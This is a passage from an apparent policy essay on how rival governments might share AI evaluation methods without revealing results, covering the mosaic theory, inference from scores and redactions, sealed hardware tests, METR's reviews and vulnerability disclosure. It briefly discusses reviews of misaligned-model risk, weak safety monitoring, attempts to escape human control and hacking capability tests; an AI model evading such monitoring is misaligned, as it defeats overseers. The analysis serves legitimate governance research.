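The government told the court that some of the information in the article had never been public. It also claimed a right to censor public facts if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them into something that would do immediate and irreparable harm. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the same facts, and that other countries either had them or could get them.

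In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the judge, Warren (1979), sided with the government. He found ideas in the article that he couldn't find in public sources, and he also gave weight to the skill of choosing and combining public facts. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, since that takes a large industrial base, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive approaches.

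His order held for about six months. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter describing a design he had worked out from public sources without seeing Morland's. A Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September, and the Justice Department gave up its case the next day, according to *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. In October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in one word in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), so no higher court ruled on the argument about collated facts. The magazine ran Morland's article in November.

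Hansen's letter supports the government's premise, since a second amateur used public facts to work out something officials considered secret. It also shows that the injunction could achieve little, because silencing one person who combines public facts doesn't stop others from doing the same.

### The mosaic theory

The argument about collated facts, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, rests on the mosaic effect. As a law student, David Pozen traced the theory's use in disputes under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Agencies used the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001, according to the summary of his 2005 article on the Yale Law Journal's page *David E. Pozen*.

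Intelligence agencies have good reason to believe in the mosaic theory, because they gather intelligence that way themselves. WNYC Studios reported that American officials opened a centre in 2005 to collect freely available material, including slogans on T-shirts. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument in disputes over information.

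*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) included a version of it in the rules for classifying government secrets. Section 1.7(e) let officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that the separate items don't reveal. That relationship had to meet the ordinary standards for classification, which required an official to be able to identify or describe the damage from disclosure. The government also had to own, produce or control the information, so the clause could apply to a collection of CAISI's own test results but not to a list that a blogger in Shanghai had assembled from companies' websites.

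Specialists disagree about whether such a rule makes sense. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, first published in 1992, argues against classifying a compilation if the compiler has added nothing of substance, since an adversary can collect the same items. On this view, a secret compilation must contain at least one secret item. Without that requirement, officials face hard cases. For example, if the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, it is unclear whether a list of 499 is classified. The paper makes an exception for compilers who add expert judgement, which is roughly what Warren thought Morland had done.

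When two governments share how they test AI models, each already has much of the information it would need to work out the other's findings, and the practical question is what else it would need.

### Running the test again

The most direct way to learn a withheld score is to repeat the test. A rival that has the tasks, the scoring code and the software to run them can test any model it can download or buy access to. There is good evidence that governments and companies do this. British and American testers ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, and Z.ai ran it on its own models.

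So a government that shares a runnable test can keep a finding secret only if it concerns a model nobody else can use, concerns a version with the safeguards off, or depends on private elicitation. UK AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards on the American models. A customer who repeated the test on the public versions would run into refusals, so the customer's score would be a lower bound. But a careful tester could separate the tasks the model refused from those it attempted and failed, and the failed attempts would show something about its ability. Results that depend on private elicitation are harder to infer. A rival that gets 30% from a model can't tell whether the model's owner got 30% or, with better tools, 60%.

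Repeating a test can also be cheap. If Britain gave The Last Ones to another government, ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, based on UK AISI's costs.

A written description reveals less than a runnable test, because a rival has to build its own tasks, and the scores it gets apply only to those tasks. But if anyone can use the model, a description that meets the Network's standard of repeatability lets a competent reader find the score, so evaluators can't make the test fully reproducible and also keep the result secret.

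### Working back from a shared scale

An aggregate score can give away more than its publisher intended if readers also know how hard the individual tasks are. CAISI puts models on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A simplified version of that scale is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(b - s)/400}}$$

where *P* is the chance that a model succeeds at a task, *s* is the model's score and *b* is the task's difficulty. Suppose a government publishes a model's overall score, 1,000, and the difficulty of every task, but withholds the results on each task. A reader can fill in much of what is missing:

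| Task difficulty | (b − s)/400 | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (b = s − 400) | −1 | 1 / (1 + 0.1) | 91% |
| 1,000 (b = s) | 0 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
| 1,400 (b = s + 400) | 1 | 1 / (1 + 10) | 9% |

If a test's easiest task is to crash a program and its hardest is to take over a computer, the reader has a fair idea of how dangerous the model is.

Withholding the score wouldn't necessarily keep it secret. The three chances in the table average 50%, and because a higher *s* always raises the average, only one value of *s* produces that figure. A reader who learns that the model succeeded in half of its attempts at these tasks can therefore work out that *s* is 1,000 and use it to predict the model's success on other tasks. For example, a rival with a secret task that it rates at 1,200 can estimate, without access to the model, that the model would succeed 1 / (1 +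 10^0.5) of the time, or 24%.

These estimates are rough. CAISI combines several benchmarks and reports margins of error, which the formula leaves out. If the score could be off by 100 points in either direction, the chance of success on the middle task could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The formula also ignores differences between subjects, so a rival would be most likely to miss an unusual strength in one subject, like DeepSeek V4's in maths, even though such a strength may be what the rival most wants to find.

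This route is inferred from the mathematics and is not a documented practice. The K3 assessment reports where the model falls on the scale but not the difficulty of each task. Omitting the difficulties is a sensible precaution for private tasks, but it offers little protection for a public benchmark, because anyone can estimate them by running enough models on it.

### Redaction as a signal

A reader can also learn from what a report leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum allows evaluators to withhold more if they find that a model has crossed a danger threshold, so anyone who knows the rule can treat a redaction as evidence that the model crossed one.

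Take some invented numbers. Before opening a report, the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Evaluators redact 90% of the reports on models that have crossed it. They also redact 10% of the others, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Out of 100 such reports:

- 20 are about models that have crossed the threshold, and the evaluators redact 18 of them (20 × 0.9).
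- 80 are about models that haven't, and the evaluators redact 8 of them (80 × 0.1).
- That makes 26 redacted reports, of which 18 are about models over the threshold. 18/26 is 69%.

The redaction has raised the probability that the model is over the threshold from 20% to 69% without disclosing any results. An unredacted report lowers that probability to under 3%, because only 2 of the 74 unredacted reports are about models over the threshold.

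How much a redaction raises the probability depends on the ratio between the two redaction rates, which here is nine to one. If evaluators redacted 45% of the harmless reports, the ratio would be two to one, and a redaction would raise the probability to only 33%.

Vaguer wording can also signal a withheld finding, as a redaction can. The Forum also allows evaluators to be less specific about the branch of biology and the participants' background, depending on the results. If a company that has always written "virology" suddenly writes "biology", a regular reader might notice.

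The Forum's rule is public, but without public figures on how often evaluators redact each kind of report, the strength of the signal for AI is a guess. The fight over Morland's article is an example from another field. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Hansen had meanwhile been running a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the first person whose entry the department classified.

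### The choice of tests

Even the decision to run a test can hint at a withheld finding. Guest and Williams point out that if a developer starts red-teaming for a particular danger, others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models could plausibly pose that danger. A sudden increase in safety measures or the agenda of a dialogue could have the same effect. If one side talks mainly about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the other may suspect that the first has seen its own models get better at them.

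For years the Pentagon issued an index of research reports' unclassified titles, then began to classify the index because the titles together showed where military research was heading. In 1976 a federal court ordered it to release the titles, but did not decide whether the compilation itself deserved protection. *Classification of Compilations of Information* also cites US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that a compilation's completeness can itself be secret. A complete list of a government's AI tests would also show a rival which dangers the government isn't testing for.

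A new, harder test suggests that models had begun to get full marks on the old one. By the summer of 2026, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's cyber ranges, and by December the institute was using a harder range, Zero Energy. Someone who had heard only that UK AISI was building a harder range would have guessed correctly that models had completed the easier one.

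But testers also replace tests because of contamination or faults, as OpenAI did with its protein test. A test's subject is even weaker evidence of what models can do, because a new law or a worried funder can prompt a test before any model has shown the ability. UK AISI also published its scores, so readers didn't have to infer them from the test design. Guest and Williams describe a plausible risk, not a case where a government learned a secret about AI this way.

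A wrong guess about the withheld finding could do as much harm as a correct one. A country that sees a new bioweapons test and wrongly infers a breakthrough may start racing to match a model that doesn't exist. Guest and Williams speculate that security agencies, which often assume the worst, are more likely to overestimate a rival than underestimate it when they lack information. They acknowledge that ChatGPT, which seems to have surprised many governments, is evidence to the contrary.

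### Remedies and their costs

Evaluators can keep redactions from revealing a finding by redacting the same items whatever the result. The two redaction rates are then equal, so the reader's estimate in the example stays at 20%. Evaluators would have to agree on the list of items before running the test, and the list would have to cover vague wording as well as blacked-out text.

Uniform redaction would make it harder to reassure anyone. In the example, an open report on a harmless model lowered the reader's estimate to under 3%. With uniform redaction, the estimate stays at 20%, however harmless the model is. It would also prevent the extra openness that some of the Forum's experts want for inability claims.

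The rule would also be hard to maintain, because a developer with a reassuring result gains by publishing it. Once several have done so, readers will suspect that developers who stay silent have found dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to enforce the rule on every developer, including those with reassuring results. Two rival governments could each do this domestically, but neither could easily tell whether the other was doing it.

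Delaying the release of a score keeps it from rivals while it is most useful to them. Warren accepted that other countries might get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but thought that gaining time could still matter a lot. In AI, a long delay soon makes a finding useless to defenders as well. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones at hacking in well under the Forum's example of 12 months, so a company could be attacked with a new ability before it was allowed to read about it. The delay also has to be the same for every report, or its length will hint at what the report found.

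Evaluators could publish coarser scores instead. If a government said only that a model fell within a band 400 points wide, the model's chance of success on a task in the middle of the band could be anything from 24% to 76%. Bands this broad would hide a lot from a rival, but they would also have concealed the gap in school maths scores that led the Network's testers to a fault in their software. A band doesn't help if one edge is the danger threshold, because the reader then learns which side of the threshold the model is on. A pass or fail result reveals the same thing, however well a device conceals everything else.

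Sharing retired tests looks like the best compromise between rivals. A model has a 99% chance of success on a task 800 points below its score, so a rival that runs an old test on a much stronger model learns only that the model is good. The rival can still study how the designers wrote the tasks, set up the software and scored the attempts. Those lessons will be somewhat out of date, since a test designed for models that gave up after a few steps won't show how to test models that work for days. Retiring a test also suggests that it has become too easy for models, unless the designers retire tests on a fixed schedule. Sharing retired tests also doesn't work for questions about making weapons, which stay dangerous however easily models can answer them.

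### An argument that fits everything

The main objection to mosaic reasoning is that officials can use it to withhold anything, because any fact might be the one some adversary is missing, and nobody can prove otherwise. Pozen told WNYC that the argument could extend to "pretty much anything", and that it may attract agencies that know their case for secrecy is weak.

Court rulings give him some support. In 2005 Pozen confirmed that the government had lost only one freedom of information case in which it relied on the theory. His most egregious example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, a dispute over access to deportation hearings. The government closed a whole class of hearings to the public and the press without having to show what was dangerous about any particular one. But the count of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is more than twenty years old and because, as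 Pozen acknowledged, the government wins most national security cases whatever argument it uses.

The case the government lost, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, is closer to the problem of AI evaluations. A reporter asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of property searches without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries who knew the pattern of searches could adapt to it. The court examined that claim for itself, found it too weak, and ordered the statistics released.

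A government that withholds a test method could face the same scrutiny. It should be able to say which finding is at risk and what a rival would have to combine with the method to recover it. An official who wants to keep task difficulties secret because the model's overall score is already public can show with a short calculation how a rival would combine the two. An official who won't share a formula for confidence intervals because it might somehow help China can't point to a finding that the formula would reveal. Hiding the existence of a new biology test is an intermediate case, because a rival could infer a finding from the test's existence but would often be wrong.

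The rival may also be able to get the missing information anyway. ExploitBench's tasks are public, so withholding their difficulties only forces the rival to pay to run several models on 41 of them.

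## Ways to share a measuring method while hiding the measurement

Evaluators don't have to decide what to delete from a report if the measuring instrument never shows them sensitive information. Nuclear inspectors needed such an instrument in the 1990s, when the United States and Russia were dismantling warheads and wanted other countries to believe that the plutonium would stay out of new ones. Inspectors could have checked the plutonium with ordinary radiation detectors, but the readings would also have revealed a good deal about how each country designs its weapons.

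### Pass or fail for plutonium

On 17 September 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, launched the Trilateral Initiative, according to *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023). Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that a state can process plutonium until none of its properties could reveal a weapon secret, and inspectors can then examine it. The project's engineers worked on the harder case of plutonium that still had its classified form.

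They designed an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. The parties first chose a few properties to confirm: that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium was weapons-grade, and that there was more of it than an agreed minimum. The measurement then took place inside a closed cabinet:

1. A gamma-ray detector identified the plutonium and the proportions of its isotopes. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240.
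2. A neutron counter looked for neutrons arriving in bunches, which plutonium-240 gives off when its atoms split spontaneously. The rate showed how much plutonium-240 was present.
3. A computer combined the two. If the counter finds 150 grams of plutonium-240 and that isotope makes up 6% of the plutonium, the total is 150 / 0.06, or 2.5 kilograms.
4. The computer compared the results with the agreed limits and turned on a green or a red light.

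The limits have to stay fixed. If an inspector could choose a new minimum for every measurement, they could halve the range of possible masses each time, and five measurements would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to 250 grams.

Both sides had to trust the cabinet. The host feared that it contained a memory chip or transmitter that would carry away the full readings, while the inspectors feared that the host had wired it to show green on command. Inspectors would usually check for such tampering by opening the device, but the host could least allow that once the device had measured a real component.

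The experts therefore required that people be able to calibrate and check the device with unclassified material, even if that material was quite unlike the items to be verified. In this open mode the device displayed all its data. In secure mode it showed only the lights, and opening the cabinet cut the power. A hidden switch that worked only in the presence of a real component could still defeat these checks. Arms control specialists have suggested building several identical devices and letting the inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take apart.

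The technology worked in demonstrations. In August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a related American system measuring a classified weapon component. In 2009, seven years after the initiative ended, Russian scientists demonstrated a prototype of the initiative's own device in Sarov.

No inspector ever used one of these devices to verify either country's surplus plutonium. The lawyers had made as much progress as the engineers, negotiating a model agreement between 1999 and 2001, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Then both countries elected new leaders, whose administrations, Shea later wrote, chose to "call it a success, and walk away". Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for a real one. The project is good evidence that rivals can design a measuring device together, but neither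 government ever had to accept a failing result from one.

### Marbles and neutrons

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it, so an undetected flaw could still reveal it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. It used a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and explained the idea with marbles.

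Suppose a host has two cups with 30 marbles in each and wants to prove that the numbers are equal without revealing the number.

1. Out of the inspector's sight, the host puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets.
2. The inspector chooses which cup goes into which bucket.
3. The host pours, and the inspector counts the marbles in each bucket. Both contain 100.

The inspector would count 100 marbles however many were in the cups, so the count wouldn't reveal how many the cups held. If the host cheats by putting 30 marbles in one cup and 25 in the other, it has to prepare buckets of 70 and 75 and hope that the inspector matches them to the right cups. Half the time the inspector swaps them and counts 95 and 105. The chance of cheating undetected five times in a row, with fresh buckets each time, is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

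In the real protocol, the cups are warheads and the marbles are neutrons. A neutron beam passes through the object to a bank of detectors, and denser parts of the object block more neutrons. The host preloads the detectors with the negative of the expected image, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, apart from random noise.

Even the noise reveals nothing about the object. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the mean, and the sum of two such counts is also Poisson. If the host's preload follows a Poisson distribution too and each total averages 5,000, the noise is about 71 everywhere, whatever the object looks like.

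The detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they have no electronics to hide anything in. In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes and detected when someone had changed the pattern. But the protocol shows only that two objects match, so the inspectors also need at least one warhead they know is real.

### Cameras with a fixed resolution

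The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another. It limited what the sensors could record rather than hiding the pictures. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an analogy for AI verification. Members could use only certified sensors with a predetermined resolution, which for ordinary cameras was limited to 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The observed country could inspect the plane before the flight or supply its own. Both countries knew before take-off roughly what a flight could reveal, and both received the same pictures.

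The treaty was in use for almost two decades. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted some flights, and Russia left the following year.

An AI agreement could fix the resolution of a test by setting the number of attempts, the number of tokens and a standard set of tools. UK AISI's model had a time horizon of 40 minutes on a small budget and 4 hours on a large one, so a low limit could hide much of what a model can do. A test on a small budget may even show no sign of an ability the model has, whereas a blurred photograph of a tank still shows a tank. A low limit would therefore suit a government that wants to protect its findings, but it would do little for one that wants to know whether its rival's model is dangerous.

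### Answer keys that nobody can read

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publish a test for dangerous capabilities without revealing the answers. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but the only practical way to recover the text from the string is to guess it. The test's writers publish the questions with hashed answers. A developer then runs its model on the questions, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches.

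This kind of test lets a developer keep its score private without the test's writers revealing the answers. An American institute could publish such a test, and a Chinese laboratory could run it without telling anyone the result. But anyone can read the questions, and the laboratory can't prove its score to others without further evidence.

Bricman's paper is mainly about how people might attack the scheme. The obvious attack is guessing, and a deliberately slow hash function makes each guess take longer. If each guess takes a second and there are a million plausible answers, one computer needs about 12 days to try them all, but a thousand computers need about 17 minutes. Trying all four options of a multiple-choice question would take one computer four seconds.

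Hashing also fails for most free-text answers. Changing one letter of an answer changes its whole hash, so a correct answer in different words counts as wrong, and graders can't give partial credit. The questions need answers that are short, have one exact form and are hard to guess, which excludes most of what a tester wants to know about planning an attack.

If a capable model can narrow an answer down to a few candidates, anyone with the hashed answer key, including a terrorist, can use it to confirm which one is right. The key therefore protects only the answers that the model can't narrow down this far. Nuclear evaluators already have this problem when they mark a model's answers, because marking an answer correct confirms it.

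### Tests inside sealed hardware

Secure hardware can protect the questions as well as the answers. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a model when its developer and the auditor don't trust each other:

1. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test.
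2. The chip computes a hash of the program inside the enclave and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check that it is the program they agreed on.
3. They release their data to the enclave, which runs the test.
4. The enclave issues the result with a signed statement of which model, test and program produced it.

The agreed program also controls what each side learns. It could give the exact score to the model's owner and only a pass or fail to the other side, much like the plutonium cabinet.

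The team built a prototype and ran standard benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1. Bucknall and colleagues mention other early pilots that kept test data private. In one, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with UK AISI and Anthropic, using a public model and public questions in place of secret ones. These pilots show that the arrangement can work, but they don't yet show that a company would use it to test its best unreleased model.

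Speed is no longer the main obstacle. The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips that usually run language models, but newer graphics chips have enclaves of their own. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical queries. Purely mathematical proofs need no special chip but take far longer. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one input correctly, and a single attempt at The Last Ones can use 100 million tokens.

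Trusting the hardware is much harder for rivals. The signature on the result can be trusted only if the manufacturer's key is secure, and the leading manufacturers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American. The Chinese government would have to assume that the US government could get the key. The host of a sealed test would also have physical access to the machine, which is what an attack called TEE.fail requires. American researchers announced TEE.fail in October 2025. It extracts secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves by tapping the wires to the memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000.

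Bucknall and colleagues add that a country could hide a backdoor in a verification system it helped to build and then pretend to comply. They suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws. That could work for software, but few outsiders can inspect a finished chip.

Elicitation is harder in a sealed system because testers can't read the transcripts. Transcripts helped the Network's testers find the fault in their school maths scores. The engineers of the plutonium device dealt with this problem by practising on unclassified material. Similarly, testers could debug their program on an open-weight model before sealing it. But prompts and tools that suit one model may not suit another, so a program tuned on Llama might elicit much less than the full capability of an unfamiliar Chinese or American model. A language model inside the enclave could adjust the prompts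 and grade free-text answers, although the Network's automated graders made enough mistakes in some languages that people had to check them.

The signed statement also identifies only the model the developer loaded into the enclave. Users can check that a company's service runs the same model if the service also uses an enclave. Otherwise, they have to trust the company. Even if the model is the same, the company may have changed the filters or tools around it, which can matter as much as the weights.

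An enclave cannot show that a developer has no stronger model elsewhere. Arms inspectors have the same difficulty with undeclared warheads, but they can look for the factories and missiles that go with them. An undeclared model is harder to find because it fits on a few hard drives.

### An evaluator who sees everything

A person can also act as an information barrier, by examining the secret evidence and publishing only a conclusion. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, has gone furthest with this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

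A human reviewer can report more about withheld evidence than an indicator light can. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

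That last point gave the public a rare look at what a redaction had hidden, since they could learn that the missing evidence was unfavourable without learning what it was. The review had modest foundations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and that the company could redact or veto what they wrote, though it did neither.

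In November METR published a second assessment, this one of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's public report had described the speed-up as significant but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version described a higher true figure as plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. An alert set to trigger at two would not have gone off at 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators could instead say that the risk was low but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

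Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers speed up their work. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, though some were hard to describe without giving them away.

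Anthropic redacted nothing from a review it could have vetoed, but it redacted a great deal from an assessment by evaluators with far better access. The content of the evidence seems to have mattered more than the formal terms of each review. A judgement that monitoring is weak embarrasses a company, but a description of how the company speeds up its research is useful to competitors. A government would probably have the same concern about an evaluation of its best hacking model.

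Anthropic and OpenAI also set terms that autumn for evaluators working inside the companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently, within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

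Critics object that the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR has itself disclosed the social ties. Its unwelcome findings in October and November suggest that it doesn't simply approve what it sees, but they don't resolve the objection about authority.

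A different objection, made by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and researchers can't develop any if they have to rely on opaque judgements. The comparison with plutonium is weakest here, because physicists on both sides agreed on how to weigh plutonium before anyone built the cabinet, so a green light had a definite meaning. Tests of hacking ability are closer to having an agreed method than tests of a model's intentions, so they are better candidates for a sealed instrument.

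### Who could do this between rivals

METR can move between American companies partly because the companies share a legal system and can sue over a broken confidentiality agreement. No court could enforce such an agreement between the United States and China. An evaluator who had seen both countries' unreleased models would be an obvious target for their intelligence services and could not be made to forget what they had seen. The Trilateral Initiative used a cabinet for this reason, even though the IAEA's inspectors were already international officials.

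Each government could instead give its own evaluators full access and exchange only their conclusions, in agreed wording. This protects the secrets but gives the other side little reason to believe the conclusions. An institute in a third country would be more credible. Singapore has led several of the Network's tests and has working relations with both powers, but it belongs to the Network and China doesn't. A new international body could employ people from both countries, but it would need years to earn the trust that critics say METR lacks after working with the same few companies.

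A third country's staff could also run a sealed test without seeing the model, so they would have much less to leak. The two rival governments could try this first on open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and Kimi K3. Both can already test those models, so each could check the sealed test's results against its own before trusting it with anything secret.

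## Software vulnerability disclosure as a model for capability findings

Sealed tests are still at the pilot stage, but computer security researchers have used coordinated vulnerability disclosure for decades to keep dangerous findings secret. They report a software flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publish it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Several groups have proposed handling the dangerous abilities of AI models in a similar way.

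### From private report to publication

A typical disclosure goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and confirms that an attacker could use it.
2. The researcher privately tells the software's maker. For open-source software, that often means a few volunteers, called maintainers. If nobody answers, the researcher can turn to an outside coordinator.
3. The maker writes a fix, called a patch, and releases it.
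4. The researcher publishes the details some weeks later, once users have had time to install the patch. If the maker misses the deadline, the researcher publishes anyway.

The disclosure deadline pressures makers who would otherwise ignore the report. The international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how makers should receive reports and publish warnings, but it doesn't set the number of days, which comes from custom. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual convention as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of seven days.

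Security researchers usually publish their general techniques without waiting. Fuzzing, for example, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input until something breaks, is taught in textbooks. Researchers withhold the specific finding, such as which input breaks the current version of a particular browser, but only until the disclosure deadline. The field therefore already separates method from finding, more cleanly than biology can.

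Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, also discloses that a flaw exists before describing it. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. This helps attackers little, because everyone assumes that a browser has undiscovered flaws. But a notice that a government had reported a biological weapons ability in a named model would reveal most of the finding.

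### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues call the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected technology and security companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic intended the program, Project Glasswing, to let defenders find flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

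By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked most of the first 1,752 serious-looking results, and 90.6% of those results were real flaws.

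Fixing the flaws was slower. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports less often. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. That figure probably understates the program's usefulness. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check and may include false alarms, and the dashboard omits flaws that partners found in their own products.

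While the flaws were unpatched, Anthropic published totals and a few examples but withheld the details. It also published a ledger containing a hash of each finding, which had 7,349 entries by November. When Anthropic publishes the details of a finding, anyone can hash them and check that the result matches the entry. Anthropic adds a finding's severity to the ledger once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name only when the disclosure window closes.

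Two governments could use the same device for test results. Each would publish a hash on the day of a test and reveal the result years later, so neither could change an old score unnoticed. They would have to add a long random string to each result before hashing it, because a rival could otherwise guess the percentage and check it against the hash. The published hashes would not expose a government that left out an embarrassing test.

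Anthropic was more open about its methods. It offered qualifying customers the instructions and software that its partners had used to search code with the model. Cisco, one of the partners, published a specification that lets others build an evaluation system like its own. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that important information could spread further.

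Claude Mythos Preview's abilities were public almost from the start. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It did not complete the institute's second simulation, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck on ordinary office computing before reaching the industrial controls that the simulation was built to test.

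Three successes in ten attempts give a Wilson interval of 11% to 60%, so the observed rate is only a rough estimate. A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

Anthropic and UK AISI publicly described what the model could do, while Anthropic controlled access to the model and to details of the flaws it had found. Publicizing the capability made sense because a bank is more likely to update its software if a government institute explains why it should hurry. Rival laboratories also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible. The leading ones may not have learned much, since OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, which it also planned to release only to selected companies.

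### Why the deadlines are shrinking

Keeping a flaw secret is useful only while nobody else finds it. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else discovers a flaw, it has a 0.95³, or 86%, chance of staying secret for three months. If better models raise the monthly chance of discovery to 40%, the chance of three months' secrecy falls to 0.6³, or 22%, although the chance of one month's secrecy is still 60%. These numbers are invented, but Google and Anthropic both gave this kind of reason when they shortened their deadlines in November 2026.

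Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company says it sees more flaws rediscovered as models improve, though it gives no rate. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that Project Zero would go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Software makers had warned the team that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some makers might stop trying to meet a deadline they were sure to miss.

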